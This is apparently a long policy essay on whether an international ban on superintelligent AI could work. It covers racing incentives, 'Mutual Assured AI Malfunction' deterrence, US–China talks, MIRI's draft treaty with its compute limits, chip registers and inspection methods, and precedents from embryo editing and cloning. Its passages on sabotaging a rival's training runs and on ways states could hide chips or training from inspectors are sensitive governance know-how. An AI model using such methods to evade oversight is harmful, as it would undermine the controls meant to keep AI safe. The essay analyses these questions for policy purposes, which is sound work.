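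The second claim relies on the same competitive pressure as Vinge's argument. That pressure helps explain why railways and computers spread, since they made their owners stronger, but it gives a state no reason to build a superintelligence it expects to lose control of. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) lists three dangers of racing: losing control, being overtaken by a rival, and provoking a war. Only the danger of being overtaken encourages a state to race.

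A determinist could reply with Vinge's point that every small advance brings its own benefit, so nobody faces the choice in this form. This is the strongest part of the determinist case. Conitzer thinks people could make the choice clear-cut by defining a red line. The line would have to come early enough that the last permitted system was still safe.

In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago, the co-founder of another technology company, rejects Mechanize's view and argues that people can speed up some technologies relative to others. A coalition that delayed superintelligence while supporting medical AI would be doing that. Mechanize also has a commercial interest in the belief that nobody can stop automation. This doesn't make the belief false, but a government that accepted it wouldn't try to stop it, and the prediction would then seem to have come true.

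### Deterrence by sabotage

States might restrain each other without any agreement. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (*Superintelligence Strategy*, 2025) expect a voluntary moratorium to fail, because armed forces want many of the capabilities it would forbid, such as hacking, and each side would suspect the other of working in secret. They think force would be more reliable. A state would fear for its survival if a rival were close to superintelligence, whether or not the rival could control the system, so it would sabotage the project. If every state expected this, none would try to dominate the others. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers avoid attacking each other because the victim could strike back.

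Hendrycks and colleagues describe a series of increasingly serious actions a state could take against a rival's AI project. It would start by spying on AI developers. It could then secretly corrupt the rival's training data or make its chips fail more often. If that didn't work, it could openly attack the data centre's cooling or power supply with computer viruses, and then use missiles. The most serious step would be to threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think missiles would probably be unnecessary. They also doubt that a state could protect its project by putting it underground, since construction would take three to five times as long and hackers could still get in.

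In the first payoff table, racing alone was worth 5 to a state. If sabotage would instead leave that state with a loss of 5 from wasted investment, the expected payoff from racing is negative once the chance of sabotage passes 50%. The main attraction of MAIM is that this threat could restrain even a government that thought superintelligence was fairly safe, which no appeal to shared danger could do.

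Deterrence also requires both sides to know where the limit is. Everyone can recognise a nuclear attack, but companies improve AI systems gradually, and the same data centre can run a chatbot or train a dangerous model. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and tests of its abilities are imprecise. A state might attack a harmless project or wait too long to attack a dangerous one. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore recommend inspections and agreed rules about escalation, but these additions require much of the cooperation that MAIM was supposed to replace.

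Secret sabotage also slows a rival without deterring it, because a sabotaged training run looks like one that failed by accident. An open attack is a clearer warning, but the target may be a nuclear power. The United States might reasonably doubt that China would risk a war by bombing a data centre in Texas, and China might have the same doubt about the United States. If either acted on that doubt and was wrong, the result could be the war that deterrence was meant to prevent.

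Sabotage also does less lasting damage to an AI project than a nuclear strike does to a country, because the project's owner can replace the chips and restore the model from a copy. Stuxnet, the computer virus that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, did not end the Iranian programme. If algorithmic progress lets smaller and less conspicuous sites do the same work, targets will also be harder to find. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves expect MAIM to postpone superintelligence and do not intend the standoff to last for decades.

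### Where governments stand

Neither the United States nor China has proposed a ban on superintelligence, but the two governments have started to talk about AI risks. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold a dialogue about AI. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, Trump said afterwards that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He said the United States led China by at least a year and that China wanted to stop American progress.

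Despite its name, the US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue also covers existing AI systems. Trump calls all artificial intelligence "super intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes it sound fake. On 10 November, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange advice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping people in charge of them (HeadTopics, *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks*, 2026).

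Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, at the annual Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Trump told the other leaders that the United States would oppose "any form of globalist regulation" and anything else meant to control or stifle AI, but said it had "some bad elements" (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026). Xi called for cooperation to keep AI under human control. In Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Bessent says the two leaders agreed that AI should not take major military actions by itself. He added that the United States would keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China. The details of the incident channel were still unsettled, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*.

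An incident channel might reduce the chance that one country mistakes an accident for an attack, but it would not limit how capable a system either country may build. The voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors that Trump and six American technology companies signed in September sets no such limit either, and it has no legal force.

China's position is less clear. In 2025, Xi promoted a World AI Cooperation Organization that could set international rules, according to Liberal.gr's *Ο Σι Τζινπίνγκ θέλει η Κίνα να αποτελέσει «αντίβαρο»*. In 2026, he urged countries to make more use of open-source AI. Rules might help a future coalition, but open models would make a ban harder to enforce, since nobody can recall their weights. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet seem intent on racing to superintelligence. Some Chinese companies do seem intent on it, however.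 The head of Alibaba has announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. In the United States, a congressional commission recommended in 2024 a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to build AGI.

The United States is refusing a joint pause, even though it is ahead and so should find one easier to accept than China would. China is at least asking for human control. Trump may think the danger is small, or he may expect America to lose its lead in a pause. Chinese leaders may be sincerely worried, but calls for restraint also benefit a country that is behind, as Trump's comments imply. Public statements can't settle either government's motives. An offer from either to let inspectors into its data centres would be much better evidence.

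### Public campaigns for a ban

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but developers went on to train many such systems. In October 2025, the institute went further with its Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and strong public support. The signatories include the eminent machine learning researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak.

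The institute's own polling found that 64% of Americans think nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. Roussel and colleagues cite a Reuters/Ipsos poll in support, but that poll found that 61% thought AI threatened humanity, which is a different question. They also treat official action since 2023 as a sign that governments increasingly fear losing control. Their examples include the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries expressed concern about catastrophic risks, and an American executive order requiring developers to share safety tests. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so official concern can also fall.

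Critics at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, argued that a ban would "hand an enormous advantage to China". This is a strong objection to the United States stopping alone, but not to a verified ban that China also kept. A harder problem is deciding when the conditions for lifting the ban have been met, since a country that expected to benefit might declare them met early. Conitzer describes a workshop in October 2026 that tried to list the conditions for starting recursive self-improvement safely. Suggestions ranged from better computer security to a deep understanding of how to make advanced AI good for humanity, and he concluded that the participants were imagining quite different futures.

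### Why genetic enhancement is different

A state that enhanced its children would wait more than twenty years for the researchers it hoped for, and by then the politicians who paid for the programme would have left office. If a government discounts future benefits by 5% a year, a benefit 25 years away is worth about 30% as much to it as the same benefit today. Rival states could also wait, because a country that started five years late would be only five years behind in a programme with no useful results for two decades, and it could copy whatever had worked.

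The pressure to race is therefore much weaker than for AI, and so is the fear that might hold a coalition together. An enhanced child cannot copy itself or escape into a computer network, and a failed programme would mainly harm the children and their families. Governments that wanted a ban would have to rely on other objections, such as the children's safety or the unfairness of letting rich parents buy an advantage. Countries disagree far more about these questions than about whether human extinction would be bad.

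Families have stronger reasons than governments to use embryo selection, because their own children would benefit first. If it helped children win places at good universities, parents who disliked it might still feel they had to use it. This could become a prisoner's dilemma in which every family pays and the number of places stays the same. A national ban could stop that competition at home, but couples who could afford to travel might go to a country where clinics still offered it. That country would earn money from them immediately, without waiting for the children to grow up.

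## How an international ban on superintelligent AI would be enforced

If the United States and China agreed to a ban, they would still have to decide exactly what to forbid and how to catch anyone who carried on. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at MIRI published a draft treaty that tries to settle both questions, with fifteen articles and a commentary on each. They thought it would be enough to prevent superintelligence if governments adopted it then, but they described its numbers as guesses and accepted that the political will to sign it did not exist.

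### Who would be in charge

Any state could join, but the United States and China would be the only founding members of the Executive Council, which would decide by consensus, so either country could block any decision. A Coalition Technical Body under the Council would collect declarations, coordinate inspectors and propose changes to the technical rules. Its director-general could change a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

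Scher and colleagues expect the next competitor to catch up within a couple of years, so a pact between the two countries alone would not last. To attract other states, the coalition would let only its members own large groups of AI chips or buy new ones freely, and it could impose sanctions on states that still refused to join. Taiwan is a difficult case because its company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors and China claims the island as its territory. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it admits inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency under a three-way arrangement with the United States. The draft's commentary suggests a similar arrangement for chips.

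### Which training runs would be illegal

The draft defines a superintelligence as an AI capable enough to "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Inspectors could not safely test whether a system has that ability, so the draft's practical rules limit compute instead.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No permission needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
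| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Banned |

The upper limit on training compute is less than a hundredth of what the largest training runs use, and a quarter of what DeepSeek-R1 used. Scher and colleagues set it low because nobody can predict how much compute it takes to train a dangerous model, and because better methods would let the same amount of compute produce a more capable model by the time the treaty took effect.

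A developer planning a training run between the two main limits would submit its code, its data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only techniques on an approved list. The Technical Body could pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities. It could also grant exemptions, even above the upper limit, for uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

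The separate limit on further training applies to existing models. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models using more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and many are free to download. The treaty would let people keep running these models but not train them much further.

Limits on compute weaken as methods improve. If the compute needed for a given ability kept falling by a factor of three each year, then in five years a legal run of 10²⁴ FLOP would match one that takes about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP today, which is in the range of the largest runs so far. The draft therefore also restricts research.

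### Finding and gathering the chips

Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared site. Many small clusters would have to move into larger monitored data centres, but their owners could keep the chips and use them remotely. Each member state would update its register of chips at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any. Inspectors would witness the destruction of broken chips, so that nobody could report chips as scrapped and keep them.

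An appendix sets out how quickly states should find clusters of different sizes. Its training times are based on an optimistic speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip. At the more usual 4 × 10¹⁴, training would take two and a half times as long.

| H100s in the cluster | Time to perform 10²⁴ FLOP | Deadline for registering it |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | under 3 hours | day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | day 1 |
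| 1,000 | 12 days | day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | year 2 |

For clusters of 10,000 chips or fewer, the deadline falls about when an owner could finish a banned run begun on the treaty's first day. The treaty text is stricter and gives states only 120 days to register everything, which looks unrealistic for the smallest clusters. According to Scher and colleagues, intelligence services can probably find data centres with about 10,000 chips, but it is unclear whether they could find one with 1,000, and finding one with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. Police would have to look for small clusters through sales records, interviews and undercover purchases.

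By the draft's estimate, smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. The Chinese authorities would have to find those chips, and the Americans would have to believe they had been found. A hidden site with 10,000 of them could perform about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, as much as some of the largest training runs to date.

New chips are much easier to track. Monitors would follow each one from the factory to a declared site, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Members could sell chips to each other fairly freely, but they would need the Council's agreement to sell the machines that make them, in case a country joined, built up its own industry and then left. The Council could also cap yearly production to prevent stockpiling.

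### What inspectors could see

In their 2024 review of verification methods, Scher and Thiergart assumed that the cheater would be a government willing to spend billions of dollars to avoid being caught. They found that most methods needed years of development, but governments could often make up for missing technology by giving inspectors more access. The development times below are their estimates, counted from November 2024.

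| Method | What it observes | What it could miss | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registers and site inspections | Number and identity of declared chips | Chips nobody declared | Under 1 year |
| Satellite images | Large buildings and power lines | Small sites, and what any site is computing | Under 1 year |
| Cameras and gate checks | Chips entering or leaving a site | What the chips are computing | Under 2 years |
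| Location signals sent by chips | Roughly where each chip is | Chips without the feature | 2–4 years |
| Limits on connections between chips | Whether groups of chips could train together | Training that needs little communication | Under 1 year |
| Power and network patterns | Whether a site's activity matches approved work | Other work with a similar pattern | Under 2 years |
| Repeating parts of declared work | Whether the work happened as reported | Work on undeclared chips | 1–5 years |
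| Secure processors beside the chips | Operations a chip performs | Anything hidden by flaws in the processor's own security | 2–5 years |
| Tests of finished models | What a model can do | Abilities the tests fail to bring out | Simple versions soon; reliable tests uncertain |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secret plans and sites | Projects whose staff stay silent | Usable now |

Checking declared chips is the easy part, because inspectors only need to examine a random sample. If 1% of a large site's chips had gone missing, checking 300 serial numbers would reveal at least one missing chip about 95% of the time.

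It is hard to tell what AI chips are doing, since training a new model and running an old one use the same basic arithmetic. But thousands of chips training one model must constantly exchange large updates, whereas a finished model can answer questions on far fewer chips and send out only text. Engineers could therefore hinder training by dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. Scher and Thiergart consider this one of the most promising methods if governments need something soon, because inspectors can check the cables without reading any secret code. The slow connections would also hamper some legitimate services, such as those that process video.

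The operator could also keep a detailed log of its training. An inspector would pick short stretches of the log, repeat those calculations and compare the results. To protect the operator's secrets, the inspector would do this in a data centre that both countries trusted, but no such data centre exists. The secure processors in the table would sit next to each AI chip inside a sealed case and block forbidden work. The case would destroy the chip if anyone broke in. Each government would have to be convinced that the other had not built in a secret weakness.

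The operator of a declared site would combine these methods to show that the site had too little unexplained chip time for a banned run. This is a demanding standard. By the draft's figures, 10,000 H100s could perform about 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a month. To rule out a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the operator would have to account for more than 96% of that month's work. If a cheat could spread the run over a year, the operator would have to account for about 99.7% of the year's work.

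The development times also assume that somebody is working on the technology. In late 2025, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on secure chips during the previous year and still expected them to take another two to five years. Until then, inspectors would have to be on site continuously, and owners would have to switch off any chips whose use nobody could verify. The draft allows lighter inspection of sensitive sites such as military data centres. Governments would probably insist on this concession, but a military site is also an obvious place for a state to put a secret project.

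### Why research is harder to check than chips

The draft would restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable, reduces the compute it needs, or helps people train it outside monitored sites. It would also restrict the design of better AI chips. States would have to stop people from doing, funding, teaching or publishing research in the prohibited category. Research on particular uses, such as diagnosing disease, would remain legal.

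Anyone with the right training can come up with ideas for improving AI, whereas chips come from a few factories and need electricity to run. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) cites an analysis by his colleague Peter Barnett of the innovations behind two leading models. About half took fewer than eight H100s to develop, which is below the size at which a cluster must be registered, though testing an idea at full scale takes many more chips.

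Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred may be critical. Governments could interview these people and keep track of their jobs. But someone outside this group might develop a wholly new approach to AI, and millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of the field.

Scher lists 28 ways to check or support limits on research. The most useful for known companies are automated. An AI system could read all of a company's code and alert inspectors only if it found signs of banned work, which would protect most trade secrets. Human auditors could also work at the company permanently, as government inspectors have done at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Inspectors could check whether training runs on monitored clusters used any unfamiliar method, since a new algorithm would be evidence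 of illegal research.

Checking training runs for unfamiliar methods could also stop an undeclared project from using monitored clusters to scale up its discoveries, but not from working on hidden chips. To find secret projects, Scher relies mainly on intelligence services and whistleblowers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI treaty could copy this and offer asylum to informants and their families. Whistleblowing works best against large projects. If each employee independently had a 0.5% chance of reporting a project in a given year, a project with 500 employees would have about a 92% chance of being reported, while one with 20 would have about a 10% chance. A government could lower these chances by choosing staff for loyalty.

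Making the research a crime might slow it more than detecting violations would. Scher guesses that total effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, because most researchers and investors obey the law. If progress is proportional to effort, work that used to take a year would take between 10 and 100 years. He calls the guess speculative. It applies best to companies and universities, because researchers in a secret government programme would have their own state's protection.

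If AI systems can do the research themselves, a covert project would need chips and a capable model but hardly any human experts, leaving fewer people to interview and fewer potential informants. The draft concentrates on training because, in August 2025, existing models did not seem able to advance AI research much just by running. But AI systems now complete a growing share of Anthropic's research, by the company's own account, so a treaty signed now would also have to monitor what existing models are doing. Inspectors could monitor only the chips they had found, and running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. However, Scher points out that searching an AI system's work raises fewer legal objections than searching a person's.

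### What would happen to a violator

A state that suspected another of cheating would first ask for an explanation, which the accused would have to give within five days. If that failed, the Council could order a challenge inspection of a suspected site, and the host would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours. No country would have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year. If the Council found a violation, it could demand closer monitoring, order the state to give up chips or call for sanctions.

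As a last resort, states could take what the draft calls Protective Actions, including cyberattacks, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. As soon as security allowed, a state would have to explain publicly what it was attacking and when it would stop. It could not use the threat as an excuse to take territory or overthrow a government. The other coalition members, including the target if it was one, would promise in advance not to retaliate against a proportionate attack.

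These rules are much weaker against the two leading members, the United States and China, than against anyone else. A challenge inspection needs the Council's consensus, and at first those two countries would be the Council's only members, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory or any finding against itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention, a model for these inspections, is stricter because, as Scher notes, it gives the inspected state no right to refuse, although no country has ever requested a challenge inspection under it.

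Protective Actions do not need the Council's prior approval. If China blocked an inspection, the United States could decide from its own intelligence whether to attack, and China could do the same if the United States refused one. Enforcement between the two main parties would therefore depend on deterrence by sabotage, which the treaty was supposed to make less necessary. Denying the accused state a vote would be an obvious improvement, but each government would then have to accept surprise inspections it could not stop.

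Leaving the treaty would take twelve months, during which the departing state would have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making machines. A government leaving to build a superintelligence would be unlikely to comply. The commentary mentions North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and then built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. It suggests stronger options, such as placing important data centres in third countries or installing switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chips. These would constrain a government that changed its mind, but each government would also have to trust a rival not to shut down its economy's AI services during an unrelated dispute.

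### When the ban would end, and how it might fail

The treaty has no expiry date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once researchers have spent years successfully solving problems in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and experts agree that the researchers' methods would work on a superintelligence. Scher and colleagues would still want strong controls on misuse and a single, globally monitored project to build the first system. They think this could take decades. Since the Council acts by consensus, either founding member could keep the ban in force after the other thought the conditions had been met, which would give the other a reason to leave.

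The first threats the proposal names are countries outside the agreement and secret state-backed projects inside it. Export controls and sanctions are meant to deal with the outside countries, and inspections and intelligence with the secret projects, but Scher and colleagues find it hard to predict how well either set of measures would work. They also worry that better algorithms, or an approach very different from today's neural networks, could let a project succeed with very few chips. A sudden advance would be worse than a steady one because the coalition would have little time to lower its limits.

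Another weakness is that the draft lets countries keep their AI chips, so a state that openly broke the treaty could start training at once. If the coalition destroyed the chips and closed the factories, rebuilding them might take a decade or more, which would give other states plenty of time to respond. Scher and colleagues deliberately chose to let countries keep the chips to preserve the benefits of existing AI, and they trust that monitoring and the threat of force would be enough. This is a reasonable compromise if governments respond quickly, but under the draft's procedure it could take a week for a dispute to lead to an inspection, while a large data centre could exceed the legal limit in hours.

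Waiting also makes the treaty harder to enforce. Chips spread, models become more capable, and governments may start building secret data centres, which probably did not exist on a large scale in late 2025. The proposal includes a gradual version that begins with joint declarations, hotlines and advance notice of large training runs, and limits training only in the third stage. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026 resembles one of the early steps.

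### Cost, intrusion, trust and definition

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty would mean giving up useful new AI, ending the American lead and hurting industry and financial markets. The American government might also have to compensate companies if it seized their chips. They reply that people could keep using today's models and that exemptions would protect specialised systems. This would reduce the losses but not eliminate them, because the next general-purpose model might have been better at medicine or science than any permitted specialised one. They mainly argue that even a 10% risk of human extinction would justify the sacrifice, which will not persuade a government that thinks the risk is tiny.

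The powers that let a government find secret AI projects could also help it control its citizens. Inspectors would have supervised access to training data, which may include medical or bank records, and states would track researchers' work. Scher warns that governments could misuse some of his methods for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. The draft's defence is that a private company that built an obedient superintelligence might give between one and ten people unprecedented power. That may be true, but a repressive government could misuse a list of researchers immediately, even if nobody was close to building a superintelligence. Independent courts would help, and one of Scher's proposals would require an international judge to approve searches, but countries with weak courts might not let such a judge overrule them.

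Hendrycks and colleagues expect a moratorium to fail because each side would suspect the other of working in secret. To address this, the draft would give the United States and China everything the Technical Body learns, so that each can reach its own conclusions. This could probably create a good deal of confidence about declared data centres. Confidence that no hidden ones exist would depend on spies and satellites, and intelligence agencies may be reluctant to share evidence that would convince others. All three studies come from MIRI, which wants a ban, so governments should have engineers with no stake in the outcome test the methods before relying on them.

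Limiting compute, which inspectors can measure, partly solves the problem of defining superintelligence. The United States and the Soviet Union similarly agreed in 1974 to cap underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons rather than argue about which weapons were too dangerous. But unlike the explosive force of a kiloton, the AI capability achievable with a given amount of compute changes from year to year. The Technical Body would therefore have to keep revising its limits, and the two main members could disagree over each revision.

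The draft treaty defines AI broadly because a ban on neural networks alone would encourage researchers to look for a different method. According to its commentary, the definition might even include spellcheckers. The coalition could extend the research restrictions to connectomics if brain emulation seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. The treaty does not cover genetic enhancement, so governments that wanted to block it would need a separate agreement.

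## How earlier bans have held: embryo editing, cloning and weapons

No government has tried to stop people from building a superintelligence, but governments have banned gene-edited babies, human cloning, biological weapons and, for most countries, nuclear weapons. Scientists and states have broken several of these bans in secret, in some cases for more than fifteen years. Even so, none of the four technologies is in common use.

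### The first edited babies

In 2003, two Chinese ministries issued ethical guidelines that ruled out starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. According to *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* (Zou, Li and Tao, 2025), breaking this rule carried no specific charge or sentence.

He Jiankui, a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, broke the ban on embryo editing. In June 2017, he began offering couples free IVF if they let him edit their embryos. The husbands were HIV-positive, and He Jiankui wanted to disable the CCR5 gene, which most strains of HIV need to enter human cells. Chinese clinics did not normally accept HIV-positive men for IVF, so the couples had few other options. Xinhua's *Three jailed in China's "gene-edited babies" trial* (2019) reports that his team forged an ethics certificate and recruited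 eight couples. The team sent substitutes to the parents' medical examinations, and the doctors who transferred the embryos did not know they had been edited. He Jiankui had taken unpaid leave, and his university said it knew nothing about the project.

One of the women gave birth to twin girls in October 2018. On 25 November, a journalist at MIT Technology Review revealed the project after finding it in China's public register of clinical trials, where He Jiankui's team had entered it. He Jiankui announced the births on YouTube the same day. Three days later, he told a scientific summit in Hong Kong that a second woman was pregnant, and the authorities then stopped his research. The third child was born in 2019. That December, a court sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan (about $430,000) for practising medicine illegally, because China had no specific law against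 what he had done. Two colleagues received shorter sentences, one of them suspended.

He Jiankui's project stayed secret for about 17 months after the first couple joined. Several scientists abroad had heard about it from him, but none of them made it public. *Addressing Conflicts of Interest and Conflicts of Commitment in Public Advocacy*, one of several studies that have tried to establish who helped him, notes that it remains unclear how much support he had from institutions and from these scientists. A coalition that relied on whistleblowers would have to make them more likely to come forward, perhaps by paying and protecting them.

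Those 17 months are also a poor guide to how long a careful project could stay hidden, because He Jiankui wanted fame and planned to reveal his work at the summit. A group that wanted to raise exceptionally clever children would have no reason to register a clinical trial, and it could let the children grow up as if nothing unusual had happened.

The ban did not prevent the three births, but it probably discouraged others. Nobody has confirmed the birth of another gene-edited baby in the eight years since. Zou and colleagues mention Denis Rebrikov, a Russian scientist who wanted to edit embryos to prevent inherited deafness. The Russian authorities did not give him permission, and he has not gone ahead.

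### The law on edited babies today

A 2020 survey of 96 countries, which Zou and colleagues cite, found that none allowed doctors to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo and that 70 had clear policies against it. Eleven, including the United States, China and the United Kingdom, allowed scientists to edit embryos in the laboratory.

In the United States, anyone who wants to test edited embryos in a pregnancy needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and Congress forbids the agency to consider such requests. This rule is part of the annual spending laws, so Congress has to renew it each year. If the rule lapsed, the FDA could still refuse permission. A separate rule stops the federal government from paying for research that destroys embryos, but private laboratories in most states can edit embryos legally.

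China responded to the scandal with much tougher laws. In 2020, it added rules on embryo research to its civil code and made implanting edited or cloned human embryos a crime punishable by up to seven years in prison. Guidelines issued in July 2024 call any clinical research on heritable editing irresponsible for now, but leave open the possibility of allowing it once scientists have shown it is safe and the public broadly agrees. Zou and colleagues think the tone has become more favourable to innovation. They also warn that three Chinese agencies share responsibility for the field, which could slow their response to a new problem.

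The United Kingdom has one specialised regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA). It can permit scientists to edit embryos and study them for up to 14 days, but nobody may place an edited embryo in a womb.

South Africa's position is less clear. Its National Health Act prohibits the manipulation of genetic material for "the reproductive cloning of a human being". *Recent Developments in the Regulation of Heritable Human Genome Editing* explains that a court could read the law as covering any human reproduction, which would make edited babies illegal, or only the copying of an existing person. Thaldar, Soni and colleagues (2025), in *Heritable human genome editing and the politics of law*, argue for the narrow reading. They point out that the broad reading, taken literally, would also make ordinary IVF illegal, since IVF involves handling genetic material.

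In May 2024, South Africa's research ethics council published guidelines that would have allowed clinical trials of embryo editing under strict conditions, including approval by a minister. The council had consulted hardly anyone except other ethics committees. After critics objected that the guidelines envisaged the birth of edited children, it withdrew them in July 2025 and replaced them with an indefinite placeholder. Thaldar and colleagues regret this because they thought the safeguards were sound. They say a doctor who implanted an edited embryo without the council's approval would still be breaking the law. The episode shows how quickly a country can move towards permitting a technology and back again, which is a problem for any coalition whose members must keep the same rules for decades.

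### Companies that want to edit embryos

At least three American companies now say they are working on embryo editing. One of them, Preventive, based in San Francisco, has raised $30 million, according to The Independent. Its backers include Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, and Brian Armstrong, head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. The company says it only wants to prevent hereditary disease.

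Glazer, Long and Marcus (2025), in *Genetically Engineered Babies Are Banned*, reported that Preventive's executives had privately mentioned a couple interested in having an edited child. The company's founder, Lucas Harrington, called this inaccurate and said Preventive would not start a pregnancy until research had shown that the technique was safe. The reporters also found that the company was looking for places where it could legally edit embryos. In KQED's *Bay Area Startups Want to Make Genetically Engineered Babies*, Long named the United Arab Emirates as a possibility but said the reporters had been unable to find out how such an arrangement would work.

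Manhattan Genomics, a New York company with similar aims, closed in March 2026 after its founders fell out. One of them, Cathy Tie, then started Origin Genomics. She showed reporters around its New York laboratory for NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*, but asked them not to reveal the address. Origin tests which editing tools can safely correct faulty genes in stem cells taken from donated embryos that carry inherited diseases. Tie hopes the results will persuade Congress to lift its ban. She was once personally involved with He Jiankui, but says he has no role in the company.

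Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* discusses the third company, Bootstrap Bio, along with the others. It also describes a conference in Berkeley in June 2025, where about 100 scientists, investors and prospective parents discussed using genetic engineering to prevent disease and to make people cleverer and stronger. Tie says she has no interest in enhancement. Fyodor Urnov, a gene-editing researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, doesn't believe the companies are being honest about their motives.

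Urnov also argues that few couples need embryo editing. If both parents carry one copy of a faulty recessive gene, each embryo has a three in four chance of being free of the disease, so an IVF clinic can usually find a healthy one. But NPR interviewed a woman with an inherited condition that causes bowel cancer, whose repeated rounds of IVF had produced only one healthy embryo, which she miscarried. She and her husband have invested in Origin and donated three affected embryos.

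These companies talk to journalists and lobby politicians, so the greater risk to the ban is that they will go abroad, not that they will work in secret. Harrington has suggested that editing might one day cost only $2,000 to $5,000 per IVF cycle, so a clinic in a permissive country could offer it to many foreign couples. Alta Charo, a specialist in bioethics law, told NPR that she fears such tourism will come next.

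Three-person IVF, a related treatment, has already spread in this way. Doctors combine the nuclear DNA of two parents with a donor's egg so that the child does not inherit faulty mitochondria (the parts of a cell that release energy) from the mother. The American spending rule that blocks embryo editing also blocks this treatment. In 2016, a New York doctor announced that he had avoided the rule by treating a couple in Mexico. According to a 2026 investigation by the medical news outlet STAT, clinics in countries without regulation now offer the treatment routinely, and some make claims about it that they can't support. The United Kingdom has allowed the treatment under licence since 2015.

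If embryo editing becomes reliable, it will probably follow the same path as three-person IVF, with a few countries licensing it for serious diseases and clinics elsewhere selling it for other purposes. The ban has held so far partly because editing is dangerous for the children, and better tools would largely remove that reason.

### Where parents may select embryos for intelligence

Selecting embryos without editing them is legal in the United States, where no federal law restricts the traits that parents may consider. Orchid Health and Nucleus Genomics also offer genetic screening of embryos. Long told KQED that some screening companies claim their tests give insight into a future child's IQ.

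British clinics may test embryos only for serious medical conditions that the HFEA has approved. But the Guardian reported in December 2025 that some British patients had used data protection law to get their embryos' raw genetic data and sent it to an American company for ranking. The HFEA says clinics should not choose an embryo based on these results, but it would be hard to prove why a couple preferred one healthy embryo to another. China and Germany also limit embryo testing to medical purposes. Many other countries have no rule about testing embryos for intelligence, often because they wrote their laws before anyone offered to predict it.

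A coalition that wanted to ban embryo selection for intelligence would first have to change American law, over the objections of companies and parents who already use the technique. Embryo editing was much easier to forbid because it was never a legal business in the United States.

### Human cloning

In 1996, Scottish scientists created Dolly, a clone of an adult sheep, by putting the nucleus of one of the adult's cells into an egg whose own nucleus had been removed. Many governments soon banned the use of this technique to make a child. The United Kingdom passed a law against it in 2001, China and South Africa also prohibit it, and some European countries have signed a binding agreement against it. United Nations members couldn't agree on a treaty because they were divided over cloning embryos for research, so in 2005 the UN adopted a non-binding declaration instead. The United States has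 no federal law against cloning a person, though some states ban it and the FDA claims the power to stop it.

Several people have said they broke or avoided these bans. In December 2002, Clonaid, a company linked to a religious movement that believes extraterrestrials created humanity, announced the birth of a cloned girl called Eve. It never let independent scientists test her DNA. The Italian doctor Severino Antinori claimed that a patient was pregnant with a clone but produced no evidence. In 2009, the fertility specialist Panayiotis Zavos said he had transferred cloned embryos to four women, none of whom had a successful pregnancy.

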